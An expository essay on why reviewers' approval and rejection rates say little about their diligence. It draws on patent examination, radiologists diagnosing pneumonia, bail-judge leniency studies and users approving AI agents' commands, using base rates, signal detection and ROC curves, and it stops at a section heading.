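# What approval and rejection rates reveal about how carefully reviewers work

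## What an approval rate is made of

An approval rate is the share of decided cases that a reviewer approves, and the rejection rate is the share they reject. Reviewers work in very different fields. A patent examiner searches older patents and publications to decide whether an applicant gets a patent. A judge at a bail hearing decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A content moderator decides whether a post stays on a social media platform. The newest reviewers are people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The agent stops before a command, and its user clicks to allow or refuse it.

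Outsiders can often count reviewers' decisions but rarely see how reviewers work, and a very high approval rate looks like carelessness. In 2002 Quillen and Webster claimed that the US patent office eventually grants as many as 97% of applications. According to 271 Patent Blog's *Is the USPTO a "Rubber Stamp"?* (2007), others have since refuted the number, but complaints about lax examination continued. Lemley and Sampat (2008), in *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate*, followed 9,960 applications from January 2001 and found that 70.5% had become patents by June 2008. They therefore rejected the label "rubber stamp", but they could not tell whether the rate was too high, too low or about right, because nobody knew how many of the applications deserved a patent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users also approve 97% of a coding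 agent's requests. Anthropic thought that so high a rate suggested reflexive clicking, though it granted that most of the requests were probably harmless.

An approval rate may reflect how carefully reviewers work, but four separate things raise or lower it, and careless work is at most part of two of them.

### What the queue brings and what the reviewer brings

The base rate is the share of the cases reaching a reviewer that the reviewer ought to reject. Whoever chooses which cases to send controls it. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists diagnosing pneumonia from 4.7 million emergency-room chest X-rays in the US veterans' health service. Emergency physicians also order chest X-rays for broken ribs, and the researchers estimated that about a third of the patients had less than a 1% chance of a pneumonia diagnosis. Skilled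 and unskilled radiologists alike will flag few patients there.

Skill is how well a reviewer tells good cases from bad ones, whether the ability comes from effort, training or talent. Strictness depends on how much doubt a reviewer needs before rejecting a case; a strict reviewer needs less than a lenient one. Chan and colleagues treat the two as successive steps. A reviewer first ranks the cases by how bad they look, which takes skill, and then decides where in the ranking to start rejecting, which depends on whether the reviewer thinks wrongly approving or wrongly rejecting a case is worse. Psychologists make the same distinction in signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a signal from noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that accept or reject recommendations, uses two measures from that theory: sensitivity, written d′, for skill, and the criterion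 for how much evidence of a problem a model requires before it rejects a recommendation.

The default decision is the one that takes the least work, so it is the one careless reviewers make. The default is to click "approve" for the user of an AI agent, and to reject for an employer with three hundred applications and one vacancy.

Most people who quote approval rates want to know about diligence, the effort a reviewer puts into finding out whether a case should pass. It is easy to confuse with skill. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a person who checks AI-written drafts as a searcher. If a draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time this checker needs to find it. V measures diligence, and κ reflects the checker's training and talent. A checker with κ = 5 who looks for five minutes finds 63% of the defects,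 and so does a checker with κ = 10 who looks for ten. The slower checker puts in twice the effort, but a complete record of what each of them caught would not show the difference.

The more accurate radiologists spent longer on their reports, though they wrote shorter ones, which is some evidence that effort improves skill in practice. Researchers can also observe effort directly. In *Attention Discrimination* (2016), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues ran field experiments with job and flat applications and monitored how much information employers and landlords acquired about an applicant, separately from what they decided.

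Low diligence can also be a sensible choice. In Lijo's model, a sensible checker weighs the minutes spent checking against the harm a missed defect does later. Suppose a defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to clean up if it slips through. To minimize total time, the checker should spend about twelve minutes on a draft when 10% of drafts are defective, about four minutes when 2% are, and no time when fewer than 0.85% are. The share of defects caught falls from 92% to 58% to zero, even though the checker's ability and conscientiousness stay the same.

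How carefully a reviewer checks depends on the error rate they expect, which can be wrong. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs of nine figures against company filings. When told that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test used one model, with its costs stated in the prompt, so it doesn't measure human behaviour. The result does fit the common worry that people check less carefully when a machine is usually right.

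### One equation, three unknowns

Call the base rate b. Of the bad cases, the reviewer rejects a share s, the catch rate. Of the good cases, the reviewer rejects a share f, the false rejection rate. The rejections then come from two piles, and their share of all cases is

R = b·s + (1 − b)·f

with 1 − R as the approval rate. Take 1,000 cases of which 100 are bad, and a reviewer who catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. That makes 80 rejections from one pile and 18 from the other, so R is 9.8%.

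Chan and colleagues use this identity for radiologists, and epidemiologists have known it for decades. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the adjustment. Solving the identity for the base rate gives b = (R − f)/(s − f), so anyone who knows how often the test errs in each direction can calculate the share who have the disease from the share who test positive. For reviewers, s and f are usually as unknown as b. And if a reviewer rejects good and bad cases at the same rate, then s equals f, the denominator is zero, and the rejection rate reveals nothing about the share of bad cases in the queue.

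Skill and strictness enter through s and f. A reviewer who becomes stricter without becoming more skilled rejects more of both kinds, so s and f rise together. More skill lets the reviewer raise s without raising f, or lower f without losing any of s. How strict a reviewer ought to be depends in turn on the base rate and on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to people who correct AI-assisted work, gives the textbook rule. Reject when the evidence is at least β times likelier to come from a bad case than from a good one, where

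β = (1 − b)/b × (what is at stake on a good case)/(what is at stake on a bad case).

The paper treats a criterion that is too lenient as over-reliance and one that is too strict as reflexive suspicion, and it counts both as the same kind of fault.

In the standard model, where the evidence from good and bad cases follows two bell curves of equal width, a reviewer with d′ = 2 at a neutral setting would catch 84% of bad cases and wrongly reject 16% of good ones. If 3% of the queue is bad and the two mistakes are equally serious, β is about 32, and the reviewer does best to reject only 1.0% of cases, catching 23% of the bad ones. If approving a bad case is ten times as serious as rejecting a good one, β drops to about 3.2, and the same reviewer should reject 7.4% of cases, catching 66% of the bad ones and wrongly rejecting 5.6% of the good ones. The right rejection rate for the same reviewer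 and queue can therefore be 1% or 7%, depending on how serious each mistake is, but a manager who saw only the two rates might well praise the higher one and investigate the lower.

### What a 3% rejection rate is compatible with

Suppose a reviewer rejects 3% of cases, which corresponds to Anthropic's 97% approval rate. The table lists five reviewers who would each reject 300 of 10,000 cases.

| Reviewer | Base rate b | Catch rate s | False rejection rate f | Bad cases approved | Good cases rejected |
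|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 3% blindly | 3% | 3% | 3% | 291 | 291 |
| Attentive and rather strict | 1% | 80% | 2.2% | 20 | 220 |
| Never wrong when rejecting, but misses most | 20% | 15% | 0% | 1,700 | 0 |
| Rejects 3% blindly, worse queue | 20% | 3% | 3% | 1,940 | 240 |

A perfect reviewer and a blind one who share a base rate of 3% have the same approval rate, although the first makes no mistakes and the second does no better than chance. Their rates would still match over a million decisions.

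The rate does rule some things out, provided somebody knows the base rate from another source. The false rejection rate f cannot be negative, so the bad cases that the reviewer rejects can make up at most all of the rejections: b·s ≤ R, and therefore

s ≤ R/b.

If 20% of cases are bad and a reviewer rejects 3% of all cases, the reviewer caught at most 15% of the bad ones, which would require every rejection to be correct. If 10% are bad, the maximum is 30%. If 3% or fewer are bad, the reviewer could have caught all of them. A critic can therefore fault a reviewer on the rejection rate alone only when the share of bad cases is known to be well above that rate.

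An equivalent bound applies to the opposite mistake, rejecting good cases. If a reviewer rejects more cases than there are bad ones, at least the surplus must be good, so the share of good cases rejected satisfies f ≥ (R − b)/(1 − b). A reviewer who rejects 40% of a queue in which 10% is bad has rejected at least a third of the good cases, however carefully they judged the rest. People cite low rejection rates as evidence of negligence far more readily than high ones, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

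*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI models build and test, states the extreme case as a rule: an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". This is the bound at R = 0, where s must also be 0. The rule can't be applied unless the machine's errors have been measured.

Estimating b is hard, but the reviewers' own mistakes sometimes help. In the X-ray data, a patient with undiagnosed pneumonia tends to come back sick, which exposes the miss, whereas a patient wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia takes antibiotics and the error stays hidden. Chan and colleagues therefore started from the radiologist who diagnosed pneumonia least often. The true share of patients with pneumonia had to be at least the share that radiologist missed, and at most that share plus the share the radiologist diagnosed. They put it between 1.5% and 7.4%.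 The method needs random assignment, meaning that chance or rotation gives each reviewer a similar mix of cases, and it needs errors that come to light afterwards. The error in a wrongly granted patent, for example, would stay hidden if nobody ever contested the patent.

Reviewers who approve nearly all of a program's decisions can leave most of its errors uncorrected. Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi, a program that rates the risk that an inmate will reoffend, and staff validators decide on the final rating. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes an official as saying that the validators' result matches the program's in 95% of cases "if not more". A 2014 report gave the program a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%, which normally means that it rated 77% of later reoffenders as medium or high risk and 57% of other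 inmates as low risk. (AlgorithmWatch words the first figure the other way round, but only the usual meaning fits its further report that more than four in five predictions of reoffending were wrong.) The program therefore gave the wrong rating to 23% of reoffenders and 43% of the others, which is at least 23% of inmates overall. Validators who change 5% of ratings can have corrected at most 5 of every 23 errors, or about a fifth.

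I think that looks much worse than it is, because the 2014 report scored the program by hindsight. A validator reading the file cannot know who will reoffend, and an inmate with a true risk of one in three who then stays out of trouble was not necessarily rated wrongly. The bound is sound, but the obvious value for its base rate, b, is often wrong, because b should count only the errors that a careful reviewer could have spotted at the time. Nobody has published that number for RisCanvi, and the agency has also adjusted the program's cut-off points since 2014.

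### Why no rate can clear a reviewer

An approval or rejection rate alone can't show that a reviewer is careful. Chan and colleagues point out in a footnote that a decision-maker can always ignore the evidence and choose at random with any probability. A reviewer can therefore reach whatever rejection rate a manager regards as healthy by rejecting that share of cases blindly, with s and f both equal to R. This holds for every value of b, including when R equals b and the numbers look ideal. The reviewer only needs to know roughly what rate the manager expects.

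A high intervention rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists rejection and correction rates among the things to verify about human oversight of AI, but cautions that a high correction rate "does not necessarily equate to desirable oversight", so someone also has to read actual cases. According to Data Protection Report's summary, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK's data protection authority, the ICO, was advising in 2019 that human reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation to an individual. But a reviewer who agrees with a system 99 times in 100 may be doing the job perfectly if the system is right 99 times in 100. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes meaningful involvement as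 assessing the decision before it takes effect, taking the relevant data into account, and having the authority and training to change it. It sets no rate of disagreement.

### Small numbers

So far R has been the reviewer's true long-run rate, but a manager has only a count. If a reviewer rejects 6 cases out of 200, the observed rate is 3%, and its standard error is the square root of 0.03 × 0.97/200, or 1.2 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 2.4 points either way. With so few rejections, the margin is a little wider above than below, and an exact calculation gives a range from about 1% to 6.5%. With 2,000 decisions at the same rate, the margin shrinks to 0.75 points.

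This uncertainty also affects the bound. If b is 20%, an observed rate of 3% caps the catch rate at 15%, but a true rate of 6.5% would cap it at about 32%.

Comparisons between reviewers are even less reliable. If 100 reviewers all have a true rejection rate of 3% and each decides 200 cases, luck alone will lead about six of them to reject 1% or fewer and about eight to reject 5% or more. A manager who ranks them will find some who look lenient and some who look harsh, and can easily come up with an explanation for each group.

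The rule about operators who never override a faulty machine holds in the long run, but a short record with no overrides is weak evidence of carelessness. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer who catches every error still has about a 60% chance of finding nothing to override in 50 cases. That chance falls to about 5% after 300 cases. Lijo applies the same arithmetic to the machine's error rate. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective, an auditor needs to check 352 drafts in a row and find no defects.

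### Which way carelessness pushes

The reviewer described earlier catches 80% of bad cases and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones, and so rejects 9.8% of a queue in which one case in ten is bad. If this reviewer pays real attention to only half the cases and approves the rest by default, the catch rate falls to 40%, the false rejection rate to 1%, and the overall rejection rate to 4.9%. If the reviewer rejects the rest by default instead, the overall rejection rate rises to 55%. The catch rate rises to 90%, but the reviewer also rejects 51% of the good cases.

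Careless reviewing raises the approval rate in some jobs and lowers it in others, so a reader has to know the job to interpret the rate. Patent examiners who are short of time have a reason to lean towards granting, because a rejection has to set out its grounds and the applicant can keep coming back. Frakes and Wasserman have studied whether short examination times lead to more grants. For AI agents, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve.

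*Attention Discrimination* (2014), the working-paper version of the study of jobs and flats, distinguishes two kinds of market. In a "cherry-picking" market, most applicants are rejected and attention helps them; in a "lemon-dropping" market, most applicants succeed and attention can only hurt. Employers, who are in the first kind of market, put less effort into reading the résumés of applicants with minority names. Landlords, who are mostly in the second, looked up more information about such applicants. The group with the worse reputation was hurt in both markets, by too little scrutiny from employers and by extra scrutiny from landlords. An unusually low approval rate for one group can thus come from reviewers who read too little or from reviewers who read a great deal.

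Researchers have not settled whether tired people drift towards the default. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, define decision fatigue as a drift towards less effortful decisions as mental burden builds up. But Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no evidence of it in a large body of real healthcare decisions. I would not assume it happens in a workplace where nobody has looked for it.

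The default can also vary from case to case. When a machine attaches a recommendation to each file, agreeing takes the least effort, whether the recommendation is yes or no. A reviewer who has stopped reading will then approve and reject at the same rates as the machine. If it recommends rejecting 30% of cases, the reviewer will also reject 30% and look quite strict.

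## Telling a reviewer's skill from a reviewer's strictness

A reviewer's rejection rate R depends on the base rate b, the catch rate s and the false rejection rate f, so one reviewer may reject more than another simply because worse cases reach them. Random assignment removes that explanation, because over many cases all reviewers then face about the same b, so any gap between two of them must come from s and f:

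R₁ − R₂ = b(s₁ − s₂) + (1 − b)(f₁ − f₂)

We can see that the two reviewers differ without knowing b, but the gap doesn't show who is better. A reviewer who rejects five percentage points more cases than a colleague may be stricter, catching more bad cases but also rejecting more good ones. Or the reviewer may be worse at telling good cases from bad, and the extra rejections may be mistakes.

Few workplaces assign cases to reviewers at random, so researchers look for places where the rota has nearly the same effect. In the US veterans' health service, a chest X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call when it needs reading. Night patients may be sicker than day patients, so Chan and colleagues adjusted for the hour, the weekday, the month and the station (a local unit, typically with one main hospital). They then tested whether assignment was effectively random, using 77 variables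 on each patient and X-ray order, such as age, blood pressure and earlier illnesses. These variables predicted very well whether a patient got a pneumonia diagnosis, but very poorly whether the patient went to a radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia often. Assignment wasn't perfectly random, so the researchers repeated the main analysis in the 44 of 104 stations where patients' ages did not differ detectably between radiologists.

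### How to draw a ROC curve

Suppose a reviewer ranks ten cases, four bad and six good, from most to least suspicious, and the order is bad, bad, good, bad, good, good, bad, good, good, good. If the reviewer rejects nothing, s and f are both zero. Rejecting the top two cases rejects half of the bad ones and none of the good ones, so s is 50% and f is still zero. Rejecting the top four raises s to 75%, but one of the six good cases is now rejected, so f is 17%. To catch the last bad case, the reviewer must reject the top seven, which makes s 100% and f 50%. Rejecting all ten makes both 100%.

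Plotting these pairs with f on the horizontal axis and s on the vertical, then joining them, gives the reviewer's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A stricter reviewer with the same ranking sits further up the same curve. A difference in skill changes the ranking, and so the curve. A reviewer who put all four bad cases at the top would have a curve that rises straight to 100% before it moves right, while one who ranked at random would, on average, follow the diagonal where s equals f. If one reviewer's curve lies above another's everywhere, the first reviewer is more skilled. If the curves cross, neither reviewer is better at every value of f.

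*Roy Models* (Autor 2026), a lecture on this research, compares the ROC curve to economists' production possibility frontier. The curve shows the best combinations of wrongful approval and wrongful rejection rates that a reviewer's skill allows, and the reviewer chooses among them according to how bad they consider each mistake.

In an example using the bell-curve model, a sharper reviewer has d′ = 2 and a weaker one has d′ = 1. Each reviews 1,000 cases, 100 of them bad. The table shows their results at a lenient and a strict setting.

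| Reviewer | Cases rejected | Bad cases caught | Good cases rejected | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper, lenient | 100 | 61 | 39 | 61% | 4% |
| Sharper, strict | 227 | 84 | 143 | 84% | 16% |
| Weaker, lenient | 100 | 33 | 67 | 33% | 7% |
| Weaker, strict | 275 | 61 | 214 | 61% | 24% |

At the lenient setting, both reviewers reject 10% of cases, so a manager who saw only the rates could not tell them apart, even though one catches nearly twice as many bad cases. The sharper reviewer catches 61 bad cases in 100 rejections, and the weaker one has to reject 275 cases to catch as many.

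When several reviewers judge the same cases and the right answers are known, each reviewer's catch rate can be plotted against their false-flag rate, with no need for random assignment. *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* compared three radiologists on scans that included 55 patients with tuberculosis. The radiologist with 8 years' experience caught 73% of them and wrongly flagged 18% of the other patients. The 22-year reader caught 84% and wrongly flagged 37%, which could be the same curve at a stricter setting. The 15-year reader caught 69% and wrongly flagged 26%, worse than the 8-year reader on both counts, which suggests a lower curve. But the gap in catches between those two readers is only two patients, so the evidence for ranking one above the other is weak.

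Inattention also moves a reviewer's point on the chart. A reviewer who pays attention to half the cases and approves the rest ends up halfway along the straight line from their attentive point to the corner where s and f are both zero. One who rejects the rest ends up halfway towards the opposite corner. ROC curves bulge above these lines, so both reviewers look less skilled than they would if they paid full attention. The first also looks more lenient, and the second stricter. The point alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is inattentive or badly trained.

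### What happened to the veterans' X-rays

A radiologist diagnosing pneumonia corresponds to a reviewer rejecting a case. Chan and colleagues started with 5.5 million emergency-department chest X-rays taken between October 1999 and September 2015. Their exclusions, which included patients with another such X-ray in the previous 30 days and radiologists with fewer than 100 cases, left about 4.7 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists.

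A patient counted as diagnosed if the records showed pneumonia within a 24-hour window around the X-ray order. A patient counted as missed if they had no such diagnosis but received one between 12 hours and ten days after the X-ray. The miss rate, b(1 − s), is the share of all of a radiologist's patients who were missed, not just of those with pneumonia.

The researchers adjusted both rates by removing the third of patients whom any radiologist would see were not at risk, and by allowing for infections not yet visible on the X-ray. After these adjustments, moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3% (roughly 6% to 8% counting every patient). Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of going home with undiagnosed pneumonia from 0.2%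 to 1.8%.

The adjustment for late infections is large. For every 100 at-risk patients, radiologists truly missed an estimated one case, and more than two others were not yet detectable, so about seven in ten recorded misses were pneumonias that no radiologist could have found. Random assignment should spread these roughly evenly, so radiologists can still be compared, but a manager who ranked them by raw misses would mostly be counting cases that they received by chance and could not have caught.

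Random assignment also allows a test of skill that needs no estimate of b. If two equally skilled radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients, and one diagnoses pneumonia in 70 and the other in 80, each of the ten extra diagnoses either catches a case the first radiologist would have missed or is a false positive. The second radiologist should therefore miss between zero and ten fewer cases. Chan and colleagues use this to rank radiologists by skill. With the same numbers of diagnoses, the radiologist who diagnoses 80 is less skilled if they miss more cases than the other, and more skilled if they miss over ten fewer. If they miss between zero and ten fewer, the test can't rank the two.

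Among equally skilled radiologists, those who diagnose pneumonia more often should therefore miss fewer cases. In practice, radiologists who diagnosed it more often also sent more patients home with it untreated. Each additional diagnosis per 100 patients came with 0.29 more missed pneumonias. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, the miss rate was 0.7 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile than at the 10th.

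Sicker patients could produce the same pattern. *The role of diagnostic skill*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, acknowledges that a radiologist who happened to get more pneumonia patients would diagnose more and miss more without being any worse. High-diagnosing radiologists did get patients whose records predicted slightly more misses. But in the 44 better-balanced stations, that difference nearly vanished and the slope was steeper, at 0.34, so sicker patients are an unlikely explanation.

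The size of the slope is less certain than its direction. The figure of 0.29 comes from comparing each patient's outcome with how often the radiologist diagnosed other patients. If the radiologist's rate also includes the patient's own diagnosis, the slope is still positive but falls to 0.08, because a diagnosed patient cannot, by definition, be a missed one.

### Why a weaker reviewer may rightly reject more

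A radiologist who diagnoses a lot and still misses a lot may be doing the best they can. Suppose the two reviewers with 100 bad cases in 1,000 both consider approving a bad case seven times as serious as rejecting a good one. The sharper reviewer does best to reject 198 cases, 81 of them bad. The weaker one does best to reject about 264, 60 of them bad. Despite weighing the errors the same way, the weaker reviewer rejects more cases and misses more bad ones. This is because a reviewer who is worse at telling good cases from bad has more doubtful cases, and when missing a bad case is so serious, it makes sense to reject when in doubt.

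The order reverses if both mistakes are equally serious. The sharper reviewer should then reject about 62 cases and the weaker one only about 8, because 90% of the queue is good and the weaker reviewer is rarely sure enough that a case is bad to reject it. A poor reviewer can therefore be right to reject few cases or many, depending on how serious each kind of mistake is.

Strictness in the sense of a cut-off thus partly depends on skill. Chan and colleagues therefore separate skill from what they call preferences, meaning how much worse a radiologist considers a missed pneumonia than an unnecessary diagnosis. In their model, each patient has a hidden health index, and has pneumonia if it exceeds a certain level. The radiologist sees a noisy version of it. Skill, written α, is the correlation between the two. It averages 0.85, and runs from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93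 at the 90th. The preference, written β, averages 6.71: a miss counts as nearly seven times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. It runs from 5.60 to 7.91. (This β is a ratio of costs, unlike the β in the signal-detection rule, which also includes the base rate.)

The best cut-off for a radiologist is

τ* = [ν − √(1 − α²) · Φ⁻¹(β/(1 + β))]/α

where ν is the level of the health index above which a patient has pneumonia, estimated at 1.635, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With β at its average, a radiologist at the 10th percentile of skill should diagnose about 11.8% of at-risk patients, and one at the 90th percentile about 9.5%. Skill alone can account for a good part of the observed spread from 8.9% to 12.3%.

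To measure how much skill and preferences each contribute, the researchers first simulated what would happen if every radiologist had average skill but kept their own preferences. The variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. When they instead gave everyone the average preference and left skill alone, the variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29%, and the variation in miss rates hardly changed. The 39% and 29% come from separate simulations, so they need not add up to 100%. The abstract of the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* also gives 39%. *Missed diagnoses*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, gives both 39% and 78% for the published study.

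Skill therefore explains less than half of the difference in radiologists' decisions, but most of the difference in how many cases they miss. How often a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia is a poor guide to how often they send home patients who have it.

### One rate for everyone

A manager who sees radiologists disagree and sets a target rejection rate can make the results slightly worse while making reviewers of different skill look equally good. Suppose approving a bad case is seven times as serious as rejecting a good one, and the weaker of two reviewers is therefore right to reject 264 cases. To meet the target, that reviewer might have to reject only 198, as the more skilled one does. This would save 57 good cases but let through nine more bad ones, which count as much as 63 good ones.

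The loss in this example is small, and it was small in the veterans' data too. Chan and colleagues scored policies on a scale where 0 is the present situation and 1 is no errors. The best single diagnosis rate for all radiologists scored −0.002, with a standard error of 0.015. For every 100 patients with pneumonia, it raised misses from 19.4 to 20.0 and lowered unnecessary diagnoses from about 127 to 123. An effect so close to zero is better evidence that uniform rates achieve nothing than that they do damage, although Microeconomic Insights reports that a fixed threshold "would lead to worse outcomes". Even the ideal cut-off for each radiologist's skill scored only 0.004.

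Improving skill helped much more. Raising everyone in the bottom quarter to the 25th percentile scored 0.059, and combining the judgements of two randomly paired radiologists scored 0.348. The second figure is an upper bound because the simulation assumed that the two make independent errors, while radiologists who work in the same place may tend to make the same errors.

The case for uniform rules is stronger when reviewers weigh mistakes differently from the society they serve. In the simulation, society was assumed to share the average radiologist's view that a miss is 6.71 times as bad as a false diagnosis. If society cared much less about misses, all the radiologists would be diagnosing too much, and a common threshold could do more good than training. Before imposing one rate, a manager should have reason to think that reviewers disagree about how bad each mistake is, or that they judge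 it wrongly. Gentzkow told SIEPR that it takes a very good doctor "to know when not to do things", and a target rate doesn't teach reviewers that skill.

Autor also describes research on the same two steps in software, which he did with Caplin, Martin and Marx. They studied programs that learn to detect pneumonia on X-rays. Engineers often train such programs with a heavier penalty for missed cases, since a miss is worse than a false alarm. The programs did better when they were trained with equal penalties and the unequal costs were applied afterwards. The heavier penalty pushes a program towards flagging more X-rays, but it also means that training rewards the program less for learning to tell X-rays with pneumonia from those without.

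### The monotonicity assumption

Unequal skill also causes problems for a popular method that economists use to estimate how a decision affects people, such as whether jail before trial changes a defendant's later life. The method compares similar defendants who were randomly assigned to strict or lenient judges. It assumes monotonicity, which means that a stricter judge would detain everyone a more lenient judge would detain, plus some others.

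Under this assumption, all judges rank the cases in the same order and differ only in where they set the cutoff, which implies that they are equally skilled. A judge who is better at identifying dangerous defendants may be more lenient overall and still detain someone whom a stricter but less perceptive colleague would release.

The X-ray data show how badly the method can then go wrong. Applied to the radiologists, it would estimate the effect of a pneumonia diagnosis, and hence of antibiotics, by comparing patients of high-diagnosing and low-diagnosing radiologists. It would find that treating pneumonia makes people more likely to come back with untreated pneumonia. This would mean that the share of pneumonia patients among the extra people diagnosed by the high-diagnosing radiologists was about minus 29%, which is impossible.

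The usual checks did not detect the violation of monotonicity. Researchers typically test this assumption by splitting cases into groups and confirming that a strict judge is stricter in each. Chan and colleagues did this by age, race, time of arrival and predicted risk, using two versions of the test, and all 16 results were consistent with monotonicity. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often did so among old patients, young patients and those who arrived at night. The violation appears when patients are divided by whether they actually have pneumonia, which the records don't show.

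One weaker version of the assumption requires only that, for every case, the reviewers who would reject it tend to be the stricter ones. It can hold when skill varies, as long as skill is unrelated to how often reviewers reject. Among the radiologists, skill and rejection rates were related, so this version failed too. The researchers expect the same problem where decisions need expertise, reviewers differ in expertise, and one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

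### Longer work on shorter reports

In this research, skill means whatever makes a radiologist's decisions match patients' true condition, and diligence is only one possible source of it. Fitted trends in the X-ray data imply that a radiologist at the 90th percentile of skill took about twice as long over a report as one at the 10th and wrote about 8% less. Chan and colleagues suggest that skill may depend partly on effort, and that short reports may reflect clear communication.

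A manager who judged radiologists by the length of their reports would have rewarded the wrong people here. Time spent seems a better sign of diligence, but it is a rough measure. On the researchers' chart, the scale of typical times per report runs from about one hour to about 18 hours. Radiologists don't spend 18 hours looking at one chest X-ray, so much of this time must be waiting, interruptions and other work. A radiologist would appear slow if they left difficult images until a quiet moment or worked in a badly organised department.

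Even exact reading times wouldn't show whether taking longer made the radiologists more accurate. The skilled radiologists were also older, more experienced and more specialised in chest X-rays, so the extra time may be a habit of experienced people rather than the reason for their accuracy. Because the comparison is between different people, it can't show that a hurried radiologist who slowed down would miss fewer cases. It does count against the idea that the best readers are simply quick. To show that effort improves decisions, a study would have to vary the time given to the same reviewers and measure their errors.

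Measured skill also reflects factors unrelated to the radiologist's diligence. Residents and colleagues may help read an image, and the emergency physician and the radiologist make the final diagnosis together. A radiologist who sees the pneumonia but describes it unclearly will look unskilled in these data.

### What the split rests on

Whether a patient had the disease became known only if the radiologist did not diagnose it, so unnecessary diagnoses could not be counted directly. Chan and colleagues calculated them from the share of at-risk patients who had the disease, which they estimated with a model at 5.1%. A different share would change every radiologist's false alarm rate, but it would not change the finding that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases, or the conclusion that radiologists differ in skill.

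The record of misses is also incomplete. A patient who falls ill again may go to a hospital outside the veterans' service, or the second doctor may make the same mistake. The researchers repeated the analysis with veterans who mostly use the service. They then repeated it counting misses only among patients likely to need admission, since those patients would be re-examined in hospital anyway. The main findings held both times.

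The figures of 39% and 78% depend on much more than random assignment. They assume that signals are bell-shaped, that radiologists know their own skill and choose the best cut-off for it, and, in the main version, that skill and preferences are unrelated. The fit for individuals is imperfect. For 597 of the 3,199 radiologists, the direct calculation gave catch rates above 100%, which the researchers cut back to 100%. Many of these radiologists had fewer recorded misses than the late infections alone should have produced. Chan and colleagues write in the published abstract that skill and preferences can be "partially identified". Differences in skill are well established, but how much of the variation they explain is an estimate.

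The word "preferences" can also cover overconfidence. A radiologist who diagnoses too few patients for their level of skill may care less about missed cases or may overrate their own skill, and the two look the same in the data. When the researchers assumed that all radiologists weighed missed cases against false alarms in the same way, the less skilled ones appeared overconfident. Feedback on their own misses might help overconfident radiologists more than a warning about how serious missed pneumonia is, which would do little.

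Chan and colleagues think the approach can work elsewhere if cases reach reviewers more or less at random, reviewers try to match their decisions to the truth, and the truth can be learned after at least one of the two decisions. Bail courts come close to meeting these conditions, since a released defendant may be arrested again. The conditions are not met when someone approves the commands of their own AI agent, because no other reviewer gets a comparable share of the same requests.

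## What judge leniency studies show

Economists have long studied bail judges because a rota often decides which judge handles a newly arrested person, and some judges release far more people than others. Approval here means release before trial, and rejection means detention. A bad case is a defendant who, if released, would miss a court date or be arrested again, either of which researchers call pretrial misconduct.

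### What the leniency measure is for

A judge's leniency is the share of defendants the judge releases. When economists study one defendant, they calculate leniency from the judge's other cases. Otherwise the decision about that defendant would be part of the number used to predict it, as happened in one version of the X-ray analysis. Economists also adjust for time and shift, since people arrested on a Saturday night differ from people arrested on a Tuesday morning.

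Economists developed the measure to find out how detention affects people. Comparing detained and released defendants proves little, because judges may detain those with the worst cases, whom courts would convict more often anyway. Economists therefore compare judges instead. Suppose chance decides which judge each defendant gets, one judge releases 90% of defendants and another 70%, and courts later convict 50% of the first judge's defendants and 54% of the second's. The second judge detained 20 more people in every 100, and four more were convicted. Detention therefore raised the chance of conviction by 4/20, or 20 percentage points, among people whose detention depended on the judge. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang used this approach in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018) and found that detention leads to more convictions, mainly because more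 defendants plead guilty.

The method doesn't require knowing which of the two judges is right, but it does require the monotonicity assumption, which is that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would release. A judge who released everyone without reading a file would meet this assumption and be very useful to the researchers.

The method also pools thousands of cases, so chance errors in each judge's rate have little effect on its results, but they could badly mislead someone grading a single judge.

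### Whom the lenient judges release

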